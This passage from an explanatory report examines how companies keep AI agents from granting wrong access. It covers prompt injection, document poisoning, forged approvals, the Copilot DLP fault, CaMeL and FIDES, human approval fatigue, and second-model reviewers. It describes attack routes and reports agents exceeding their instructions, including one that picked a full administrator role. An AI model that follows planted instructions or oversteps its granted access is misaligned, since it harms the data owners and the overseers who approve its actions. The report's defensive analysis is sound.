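Current permissions can also be wrong. An employee may have shared a folder with the whole company years ago because that was easier than listing six names. Few people opened it because few knew where it was. An assistant that searches by meaning will find the folder for anyone who asks a related question, and each permission check will correctly allow it. Access reviews can correct such permissions, but slowly. In the meantime, Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting can hide chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends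 it for sites that hold sensitive information.

### Who may write to the collection

Permission filters don't protect against a false document that the user is allowed to read. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on Copilot as it worked in 2024. The researchers stored a document among genuine ones that contained false business information and an instruction for Copilot to prefer it. When a user asked about the subject, Copilot repeated the false information. Even a perfect permission filter would have let the document through, because the user had permission to read it.

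The study also found that Copilot could draw on a document's cached contents after someone had deleted it. A poisoned document may therefore still influence Copilot for a time after deletion, and Copilot may still expose the contents of a secret one.

When an agent decides access, anyone who can edit a policy page can influence every decision that relies on it. If 30 people can edit the project wiki and the help-desk agent looks for access rules there, all 30 can change who gets into the finance folder, even though none of them has permission to edit the group that controls access to it. The company could keep its access policies in a separate collection with two or three editors and have the agent take rules only from there, while still letting it search the wiki for background.

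*Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*, from the identity-software company Auth0, suggests labelling incoming documents as unknown, partner or verified, and keeping agents from retrieving them until a reviewer raises the label. This would delay access to new documents, and it works only if the reviewer checks the content. A cruder rule is to exclude outside email from the agent's search. Microsoft says an organisation's policies can exclude external emails from the material Copilot draws on. This blocks an outsider's most obvious route, but an agent could still read the outsider's message if an employee pasted it into an internal page.

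### When Copilot ignored confidentiality labels

Organisations can also keep an assistant away from documents that its user may read. In Microsoft 365, an employee can give an email or file a label such as "Confidential", and an administrator can set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that excludes items with that label. Copilot may still list an excluded item as a source, but it should not use the contents. In terms of the intersection rule, the policy removes the agent's permission but not the user's.

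In early 2026 this limit failed for some emails. In a notice of 3 February, quoted by Office365ITPros, Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected. There was no attacker, and administrators had not misconfigured their policies.

According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft identified the fault and began to deploy a repair within three hours of first logging it. Microsoft later dated the problem to 21 January, which could be when an update broke the policy or only when customers first complained. The repair took much longer to reach everyone. TechInformed reports that it had reached most of the affected systems by 20 February, and Microsoft later said the repair had been deployed worldwide. In its incident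 notices, Microsoft did not disclose when the defect first appeared, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed.

Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". That is probably right about ordinary users' permissions, since the user had written the emails herself. But the policy exists to keep such text away from the model even when the user may read it. While the fault lasted, an attacker who redirected an employee's Copilot could have reached confidential drafts that the policy should have blocked. No report shows that this happened. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether any data had left an organisation.

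The fault shows how much the protection of data depends on each application used to reach it. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) explains that each application is responsible for checking whether a policy exists and which labels it covers. An application that omits the check, or gets it wrong for two folders, can expose documents that other applications protect. Microsoft has not said whether such an error caused the fault, but customers can test for these gaps by labelling a harmless email, moving it through each folder and asking Copilot about it.

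Even when the policy works, it does not cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025, according to Microsoft. It also can't scan files that users upload directly into a prompt. At first it protected stored files only in SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announces an extension to other locations, including users' own computers.

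### Do narrow rights make agents less useful?

People buy these assistants largely because they can search everything at once. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* observes that Copilot's value depends on broad access to company data. If Ruth doesn't know which of 400 files answers her question, a token that covers only the files she names would defeat the purpose of asking.

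Limiting what an agent can read and do can block a lot of legitimate work. When El Helou and colleagues used a model to limit agents' scopes, it often refused valid requests on tasks that needed three tools. Balashov and colleagues describe a prototype that prevents Copilot from combining an external email with internal files in one query. In their simulation, this removed the route that EchoLeak had used, but it would also stop Ruth from making an ordinary request, such as asking the assistant to check Paul's figures against the forecast.

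Auth0 notes that an agent's needs can change from moment to moment, and that constantly switching between roles leads teams to grant one overly broad role that covers every possibility. A strict design may therefore protect less than a moderate one if teams bypass it in this way.

The objection is much weaker for routine work. A nightly job that lists inactive accounts needs the same few permissions every night, so an administrator can write them down once and no model has to infer them. Reading and acting can also have different limits. Ruth's assistant might search widely but have no tool for sending mail or sharing files while searching. Auth0 recommends starting each session in read-only mode and adding a right, such as deleting a file, only after an explicit step that the system records. A read-only assistant keeps most of its usefulness for answering questions, but it can still leak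 data if its answer can load an image from an outside address. Requests for more rights also interrupt the user, who may come to approve them all without reading them.

### When granting access is the job

Least privilege is least useful at the help desk, where the agent's task is to change permissions. Under the intersection rule, if Paul counts as the user, the agent can't give him access to the finance folder, because he has no right to add himself to "finance-read". The rule would also block an honest contractor who made the same request. To grant such requests, the agent must use authority delegated by someone who may add people to the group, such as Ruth.

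The company can make the delegated right extremely narrow, for example by issuing a token that permits only adding Paul to "finance-read" until the end of March. That action is exactly what Paul wants, whether Helen approved his request or he forged her approval, so the token's narrowness gives no protection against the forgery.

Limits on the agent's rights can still reduce the harm from a wrong grant. The company can bar the agent from administrative roles and payroll, make every grant expire, and leave decisions about the most sensitive groups to people. It can also cap the number of grants. An agent that receives 10,000 requests a year handles about 27 a day, so a limit of 50 grants a day would rarely block legitimate requests. The limit would stop an attacker who tried to add hundreds of accounts, but not Paul, who needs only one grant.

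The authorisation server could stop Paul by refusing to issue the token until Helen approves the request from her own account. The forged attachment would then not get him access, even if it convinced the agent. But the agent would only be carrying out Helen's decision. If the policy instead lets in any contractor with a good business reason, there is no approval for the server to check, and someone or something has to judge what Paul wrote.

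## Can untrusted text be kept from determining the decision?

Since narrow rights don't stop Paul's forged approval, the company can instead control which parts of the decision his text is able to affect.

### A form and a fixed rule

In the simplest design, a model turns each message into a short form and ordinary code makes the decision. The help desk's form might have five fields:

| Field | Where the value comes from | Can Paul's text change it? |
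|---|---|---|
| Person who needs access | The account that sent the email | No |
| Folder | The model's reading of the email | Yes |
| End date | The model's reading of the email, up to the end of the contract | Yes, within that limit |
| Manager | The staff directory | No |
| Approval | The company's approval system | No |

The code grants access only if the folder's rule allows contractors and the approval system has a record of the manager's approval for this person, folder and end date. The model has no account-management tool, and the code never processes the email.

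Constrained decoding can restrict the model to generating values the form accepts. If the folder field accepts only names from a list of 400, a planted instruction can make the model pick the wrong folder, but the instruction itself can't pass through the field to another program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) suggests a similar form, with no free-text answers, for a medical chatbot's summary of a patient's symptoms. A free-text field for "reason for request" would let a planted instruction reach any model that later read it.

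*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, a choice among 400 folders carries less than nine bits, and free text has no fixed limit. The paper suggests that a policy might accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text even for a consequential action, because this limits the attacker's influence to one bit.

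That makes sense against planted instructions, which need more room than one bit, but it can fail badly for an access decision. Suppose the form also asked "Has the manager approved?" and the model answered from Paul's attachment. Paul would need to control only that one-bit answer. The code must not treat an answer that comes from Paul's text as proof, however short it is.

### Patterns for larger tasks

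Some access tasks can't be handled with a single form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for such tasks, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

The action-selector pattern suits a help desk's first contact with users. The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as "open an access request" or "send a link to the password settings", and never receives the results. Untrusted text therefore can't make it take an action outside the list, but the model also can't handle requests the designers didn't anticipate.

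Under plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to her boss, an instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change what the email says. A fixed plan would stop Paul from adding a search of the payroll records, but not from changing the folder named in a call already in the plan.

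Map-reduce suits access reviews better. For each person, a separate model with no tools reads the file and returns a short answer in a fixed format. The system then combines the answers. In the researchers' hiring example, a candidate can use her file to inflate her own score but can't lower anyone else's. Similarly, a contractor who falsely claims to need his old access could fool the model that reads his file, but his claim wouldn't affect the answers about his colleagues.

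In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which splits the work in a similar way to ConductorOne's agents. A quarantined model without tools reads outside text, and a privileged model plans and calls tools. But the privileged model doesn't need to see even a summary of the text. It can refer to the quarantined model's answer by a name, such as "$folder", and ordinary software substitutes the value when a tool runs. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes its plan as a program.

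The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes a user's message once the agent has turned it into a specific query. It addresses a weakness in most of the other patterns, which depend on the trustworthiness of whoever gives the agent its task. At a help desk, that person may be the attacker. If the plan were based on Paul's email, Paul would control the plan, so the company has to base it on its own procedure and treat his email only as data.

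### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known system of the code-then-execute kind. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to find out which folder Paul wants and ask his manager about it. CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

1. The privileged model receives Ruth's request, but not Paul's email, and writes a short Python program. The program settles which tools will run, in what order and under what conditions.
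2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs something from Paul's email, it gives the email to the quarantined model with a question, such as which folder he wants.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The folder's name carries the tag of Paul's email, and so does anything the program computes from it. Helen's address carries the tag of the staff directory.
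4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the policy for that tool. The policy might let a message to Helen include the folder name from Paul's email, but not let that email supply the address.

Paul's email may still contain a planted instruction, and the quarantined model may follow it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that such an instruction can corrupt the quarantined model's answer but can't add a request to the plan.

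The tags can miss some influences. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows how a program could reveal whether a customer's bank balance is high. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the program first sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. CaMeL tags the variable as secret when the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and public, so CaMeL lets the program email the value "rich" to an outsider.

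Garby and colleagues found another leak, in the loop that reruns a program after a failure. A secret can affect whether the policy blocks a run, and CaMeL's tags don't cover the loop. An attacker who can keep the loop going could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. Both examples concern secrets, but the tags could presumably miss a condition based on Paul's text in the same way, and that condition could affect a grant. CaMeL has no general proof that rules out such gaps, and its developers call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

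### FIDES and the rule for a grant

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. When the system combines data, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people who could read every input may read the result.

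Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates confidentiality labels with an example that involves no attacker. Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya with a preview of sales figures, and another from Marco with a question about sales. Marco isn't authorised to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second. A reply based on both emails may go only to people allowed to read both, so its label is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, and the assistant can't send it to Marco on its own.

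For an access decision, the integrity label matters more. Costa and colleagues propose that a consequential tool call may run only if the decision to make the call and all its arguments are trusted. If ℓ(x) is the integrity label of x, and ⊔ gives U whenever either side is U, the rule for a grant is:

ℓ(decision to grant) ⊔ ℓ(person) ⊔ ℓ(folder) ⊔ ℓ(end date) = T

A grant of access must not depend on low-integrity data. Applied directly to Paul's email, this rule would block every request, honest or not, because the folder's name comes from the email.

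FIDES can set different rules for different arguments. For instance, a policy on sending messages can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. The company can use this by giving the agent one tool that asks a manager for approval and another that grants access. The first accepts a folder and end date from an untrusted email, but the second does not. Once Helen has approved, the grant takes both values from her approval, which is a trusted record. Paul chose the folder, but someone with authority has confirmed it.

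CaMeL and FIDES differ in how they plan. A CaMeL program can't change its plan after reading an email. FIDES normally hides untrusted text from its planning model but lets the model open it, and labels everything the model does afterwards as untrusted. After reading an unusual request in full, the model can still write a summary, but it can't grant access.

### Security, usefulness and cost

Policy checks provided most of the protection when Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. An ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times, excluding cases that they thought the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES, or against the ordinary agent once they had added labels and checks to it. Without the checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through.

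The researchers also gave the system ideal labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in a field marked as trusted. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields an attack will use.

The checks also blocked legitimate work. This table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

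| Workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack workspace | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some failures were due to the model's limited ability. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Calls to the quarantined model also take time and use more tokens, though Costa and colleagues don't measure how much.

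CaMeL has a similar cost. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues report that switching on its policy checks halved its usefulness.

Filters can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks, and they don't guarantee that attacks will fail. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the detector PIGuard with a recent model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard reduced the success rate of a fixed attack to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks generated for the test still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

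More importantly, filters and training only lower the odds that each attempt succeeds, so an attacker who keeps trying may eventually get through. A policy check doesn't depend on the text's wording, so rewording a forged approval doesn't help the attacker as long as the labels and the policy are right. An attacker may be able to exploit a mistake in either one every time, but an administrator can find it by reading the policy or testing it.

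Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that better models will close this gap soon. They note that computer vision researchers have spent over a decade studying images designed to fool models and still haven't solved the problem. They believe general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for specific jobs.

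### Newer systems

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that tests like these overstate how much policy checks reduce an agent's usefulness. An ordinary agent often has to ask a person before it does anything consequential, so they counted the tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, 59.1%.

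PRUDENTIA is built on FIDES but gives the planning model the labels and policies, so that the model can avoid opening text that would block a later step. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

Endorsing a whole email would be dangerous at the help desk. If Ruth endorsed Paul's email because it looked like an ordinary request, the system would trust everything in it, including his claim about Helen. A safer system would require someone with authority over each fact to endorse it separately.

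Garby and colleagues address the missing proof with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They used proof-checking software to verify that labels spread correctly through any program written in it. On the banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL run without its policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Those two successes don't necessarily contradict the proof, which covers how labels spread but not whether every policy is right.

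*Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser approach in which one agent explores the untrusted material and sends only short hints to another agent, which acts on them. In tests, this greatly reduced successful attacks and preserved much of the original agent's usefulness, but it has no formal guarantee. Keeping hints short is also a poor safeguard for access decisions, because a false hint as short as "manager approved" could be enough to get access granted.

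Companies can already try some of these ideas. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026), Microsoft announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. FIDES checks each sensitive tool call and can refuse it or ask a person. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on an experimental version for GitHub's command-line coding assistant that doesn't yet cover all tools.

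### Paul asks again

With these designs, Paul's request for the finance folder would go differently:

1. The mail system authenticates the account that sent the email. A model classifies the message as an access request, and the software starts the company's standard procedure.
2. A quarantined model reads the email and the attachment and returns a folder and an end date. The form has no field for the claim that Helen has approved.
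3. Ordinary code looks up the folder's rule, which requires a manager's approval, and finds in the staff directory that Paul's manager is Helen.
4. The approval system asks Helen, through an application where she signs in with her own account, whether Paul may read the finance folder until 31 March.
5. Helen has never heard of the request, so she refuses. If she had approved, the system would have recorded the person, folder and date, and the code would have granted exactly that.

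The confirmation has to go through a channel that Paul doesn't control. A reply to his email, or a call to a number in his attachment, might reach an accomplice. Meta's support assistant made this mistake when it sent a code to an email address that the attacker had just supplied. The company should take Helen's contact details from its own records, even if Paul says she is travelling and has a new number.

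CaMeL or FIDES could refuse Paul without this step, because the forged approval would carry an untrusted label. But they would also refuse an honest contractor whose attachment was genuine. Asking Helen avoids this, but it delays the decision and takes some of the managers' time. If 500 managers shared the help desk's 10,000 requests equally, each would answer 20 a year.

The table applies the complete design to the seven routes by which Paul's text could originally reach the decision.

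| Route | What Paul can still do |
|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Make the model choose a different folder or date, which Helen then sees |
| False evidence | Claim that Helen approved, but the code ignores the claim |
| Poisoned policy document | Nothing, unless somebody copies the false rule into the code |
| Outside text that looks internal | Get a request made in a colleague's name, if the code takes the name from the ticket instead of the sender's account |
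| Slanted summary | Influence Helen, if the question includes his own explanation |
| Hand-over to a stronger agent | Nothing, if that agent checks the approval record instead of another agent's note |
| Saved memory | Nothing, because an old approval covers only one folder and one period |

Paul can still choose which folder to request, as any honest contractor must be able to. He can also keep sending requests in the hope that Helen approves one by mistake.

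### What remains exposed

A policy check enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Suppose the company's rule lets a contractor into any folder if his manager approves. Paul's manager, Helen, runs the warehouse and may sincerely approve his access to finance data without knowing what is in the folder. Ruth, who owns the data, would have refused, but the rule doesn't require her consent.

Labels can be wrong as well. In Microsoft's experimental version of FIDES, data from a tool is trusted and public unless the developer labels it otherwise, so the protection is lost if the developer forgets a label. In Microsoft's work with GitHub, files and issues from private repositories are labeled as trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's message into a private issue, that message apparently becomes trusted too.

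The design also depends on accurate records. If Paul can get the directory to list a friend as his manager, the friend will receive the question and approve. If another agent updates the directory from emails, Paul may not need to break into anything. That agent would copy his claim into the directory, and the help desk would treat it as a trusted fact. Any program that writes to an authoritative record therefore needs the same protection as the one that grants access.

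Agents that pass work to each other can lose the labels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes three cooperating agents, each protected by CaMeL. An attacker planted an instruction in a database. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the text as untrusted, but the third agent's planning model read it directly and emailed private information to the attacker. Microsoft's prototypes try to prevent this by sending labels with each tool request and result.

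A model can also misread a request without any attack. An honest contractor might ask for "the finance timesheets" and the model might select the finance folder. The value fits the form, and Helen may approve it without noticing the mistake. Costa and colleagues saw a related error in the simulated bank. The user had asked an agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed the password because one payment was large, without reading the payment's description. This broke no rule, because the amount was trusted data, but the amount alone was weak evidence that the payment was suspicious.

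The hardest policies are those that require a judgement about what Paul wrote. Suppose contractors may enter the finance folder if they have a good business reason. The company could replace this rule with one that code can check, such as requiring assignment to a finance project in the project register. That would handle routine requests but turn away a contractor whose urgent job wasn't in the register yet.

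Alternatively, a quarantined model could score each contractor's reason on its own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that, in their hiring example, a planted instruction could still make such a model report that a candidate has many years of experience. The candidate could also lie about her experience. Paul could likewise lie about his business reason, and a score based on his account would still be low-integrity data. If the company keeps both the open-ended policy and the rule that no grant may depend on such data, the model can only advise. It can show Ruth Paul's reason, clearly marked as his claim, and she has to decide.

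## Do human approvers, second models and logs catch wrong grants?

Ruth's decision protects the finance folder only if she notices that something is wrong with a request. She may have forty other requests waiting, nearly all harmless, each with a recommendation beside it.

### How much access reviewers take away

The best measurements come from access reviews. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case, from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the permissions they examined. Ten identity specialists interviewed for the 2024 paper estimated that 22.8% of permissions in medium and large organisations are excessive. If that was true in the real case, the reviewers removed at most one in 19 of the excessive permissions. The estimate is only ten people's judgement,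 but it would take a very large error to explain the difference between 22.8% and 1.2%.

Reviewers have reasons to leave access unchanged. If Ruth, a reviewer, wrongly revokes a colleague's access, he complains within the hour. If she wrongly keeps it, nobody notices, and she shares any blame with everyone who approved it before her. She may also not know what a permission does. Interviews in *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) found that the main difficulties included technical complexity and the scale and frequency of reviews.

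Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment without most of these pressures. They gave 102 people at a German university, mostly students, a one-page description of an imaginary marketing department and 160 permissions to review, half of them excessive. The page contained enough information to judge every permission correctly. Even so, 21.6% of the access that participants kept was excessive.

The software preselected "accept" for every permission for some participants and "reject" for others. The researchers later regrouped the decisions by whether the preselected answer was correct. When it was correct, 17.8% of the access that participants kept was excessive, compared with 23.8% when it was wrong. These figures would have been 0% and 100% if participants had always followed the preselected answer, so most of them thought for themselves, but two left every preselected answer unchanged.

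Unlike a preselected button, a model can give a fluent argument for its suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Ruth is in the same position if she can approve with one click but has to phone Helen to find out that the approval is forged.

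### Approval fatigue

The largest direct test of approval fatigue concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

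Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Ruth might guard her own folder more carefully. Still, the test is much stronger evidence than a high approval rate, which could mean that most requests are safe. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

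Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily help them catch the bad ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants reviewed each action separately. Others first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the published figures imply that the rule-writers let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with about 40% for those who reviewed each action. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in their group.

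A company can test whether its approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long approvers take and how often they refuse, and sending them harmless but incorrect proposals that the system blocks even if they approve. Ruth, for example, might get an invented request with a forged approval every few weeks. Speed alone is a crude signal, because time spent didn't correlate with quality overall in Baumer and colleagues' experiment, though the six people who finished all 160 decisions in six minutes or less did much worse than average. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests rotating people between tasks and assigning oversight only to those with the expertise to judge the output.

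### What the approver needs to see

Even an attentive approver can't correct a mistake if her screen doesn't show the information that would reveal it. If Ruth sees only the model's statement that Helen has approved, the recommendation and all of Ruth's evidence for it come from the same forged attachment. To check independently, Ruth needs at least one record that neither Paul nor the model could have written, such as an entry in the approval system.

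Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the approval screen affects people's decisions. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted instruction causes the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the file's history reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens.

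| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

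Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The benefit of reorganising them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens could plausibly be anything from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Where the problem depended on several earlier steps, the volunteers did equally badly with both screens, making seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each. Real approvers see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they have less reason to stay alert.

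According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it examined partly to uninformative approval prompts, and 80 partly to users who had switched the prompts off.

Hossain and colleagues took the facts on their screens from software that recorded the agent's actual tool calls, never from the agent's account. Ruth's screen should do the same. It should show Paul's name, the finance folder, the end date and the rule that applies, and state that the approval system has no record from Helen. It should label any explanation from Paul as his. It could also show how far Ruth can undo the decision, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes for permission prompts in general. Even if she removes Paul from the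 group tomorrow, she can't recall files he has already copied.

The system could show Ruth the model's recommendation only after she has made her own decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on AI advice when they had to decide before seeing it. This would slow Ruth down, so a company might require it only for its most sensitive folders.

### An approval step that doesn't cover email

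A careful approver also can't stop an action she is never asked to approve. Azure SRE Agent, the Microsoft cloud agent that can borrow its user's permissions, has a "Review" mode in which it asks an administrator for approval. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, it asks only before operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a server. It can still send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without asking.

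An attacker might plant an instruction in an error message that the agent reads during an investigation. If the instruction leads the agent to restart a server, the administrator sees Approve and Deny buttons, but she may see nothing if it leads the agent to email the server's configuration to the attacker, which could do more harm. To guard against this, a customer has to set separate rules for individual tools. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature, instead bases its defaults on the kind of action, asking the user before any tool creates, changes or deletes something. If GitLab's software can't work out which rules apply, the agent gets no tools.

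New Azure agents start in Review mode, but their incident response plans and scheduled tasks now act without approval by default. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation gave Review as the default for incident plans. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automate those they always approve. This is sensible if the administrator has been reading the proposals, but approving them out of habit would produce the same record and lead the company to automate actions that nobody had checked.

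### A second model as approver

Several makers of coding agents have responded to approval fatigue by having another model review the agent's actions. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, commands on an approved list run immediately. Other commands run where possible in a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, a model judges the rest, using the user's current request and any custom instructions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak say this model can also open files in the user's project, because a command to run a script reveals little about what the script does. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can try something safer. Gomes and McPeak don't publish how many of its decisions are wrong.

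Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature, in which a separate agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports how it performed.

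| Product | Test | Dangerous actions wrongly approved | Harmless actions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% | – |
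| Codex | Synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions | 9.7% | – |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | 0.7% | – |
| Codex | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% at most |
| Cursor | – | Not published | Not published |

The companies produced these figures themselves, using different tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Codex's 0.7% miss rate rises to 9.8% when OpenAI includes attacks that delete or alter data, although its researchers considered many of the additional misses minor. Codex's 0.9% figure counts refusals of requests that users had approved, and some of those users may have approved carelessly.

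In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, Claude Code's classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Paul's attachment is the kind of "approval-shaped evidence" that Anthropic says the classifier accepts without checking what the approval covers.

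The classifier does better when the request and the action plainly conflict. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the grant.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the classifier, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the newer ones.

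### When two checks share a weakness

The chance that two checks both miss a bad request is the chance that the first misses it times the chance that the second misses a request the first has missed. Suppose the help desk's first model wrongly grants ten requests a year, and a second model misses 17% of bad requests on average. About two wrong grants remain if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but all ten remain if each request contains a forged approval that fools both models.

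Anthropic's experiment shows that even a person and a model can miss the same dangerous commands. Testers refused 137 (14.6%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 that it let through. Some commands probably looked harmless, which made them hard for both to catch. Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

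Two models are likely to share a weakness if they read the same text. Cursor's classifier can open a project file to check what a script does, but a planted instruction in that file might then influence both the agent and the classifier. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive such text, so it can't check whether the agent found a job number in a record or made it up. Two models from the same company may also have learned the same tendencies. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide guarantees.

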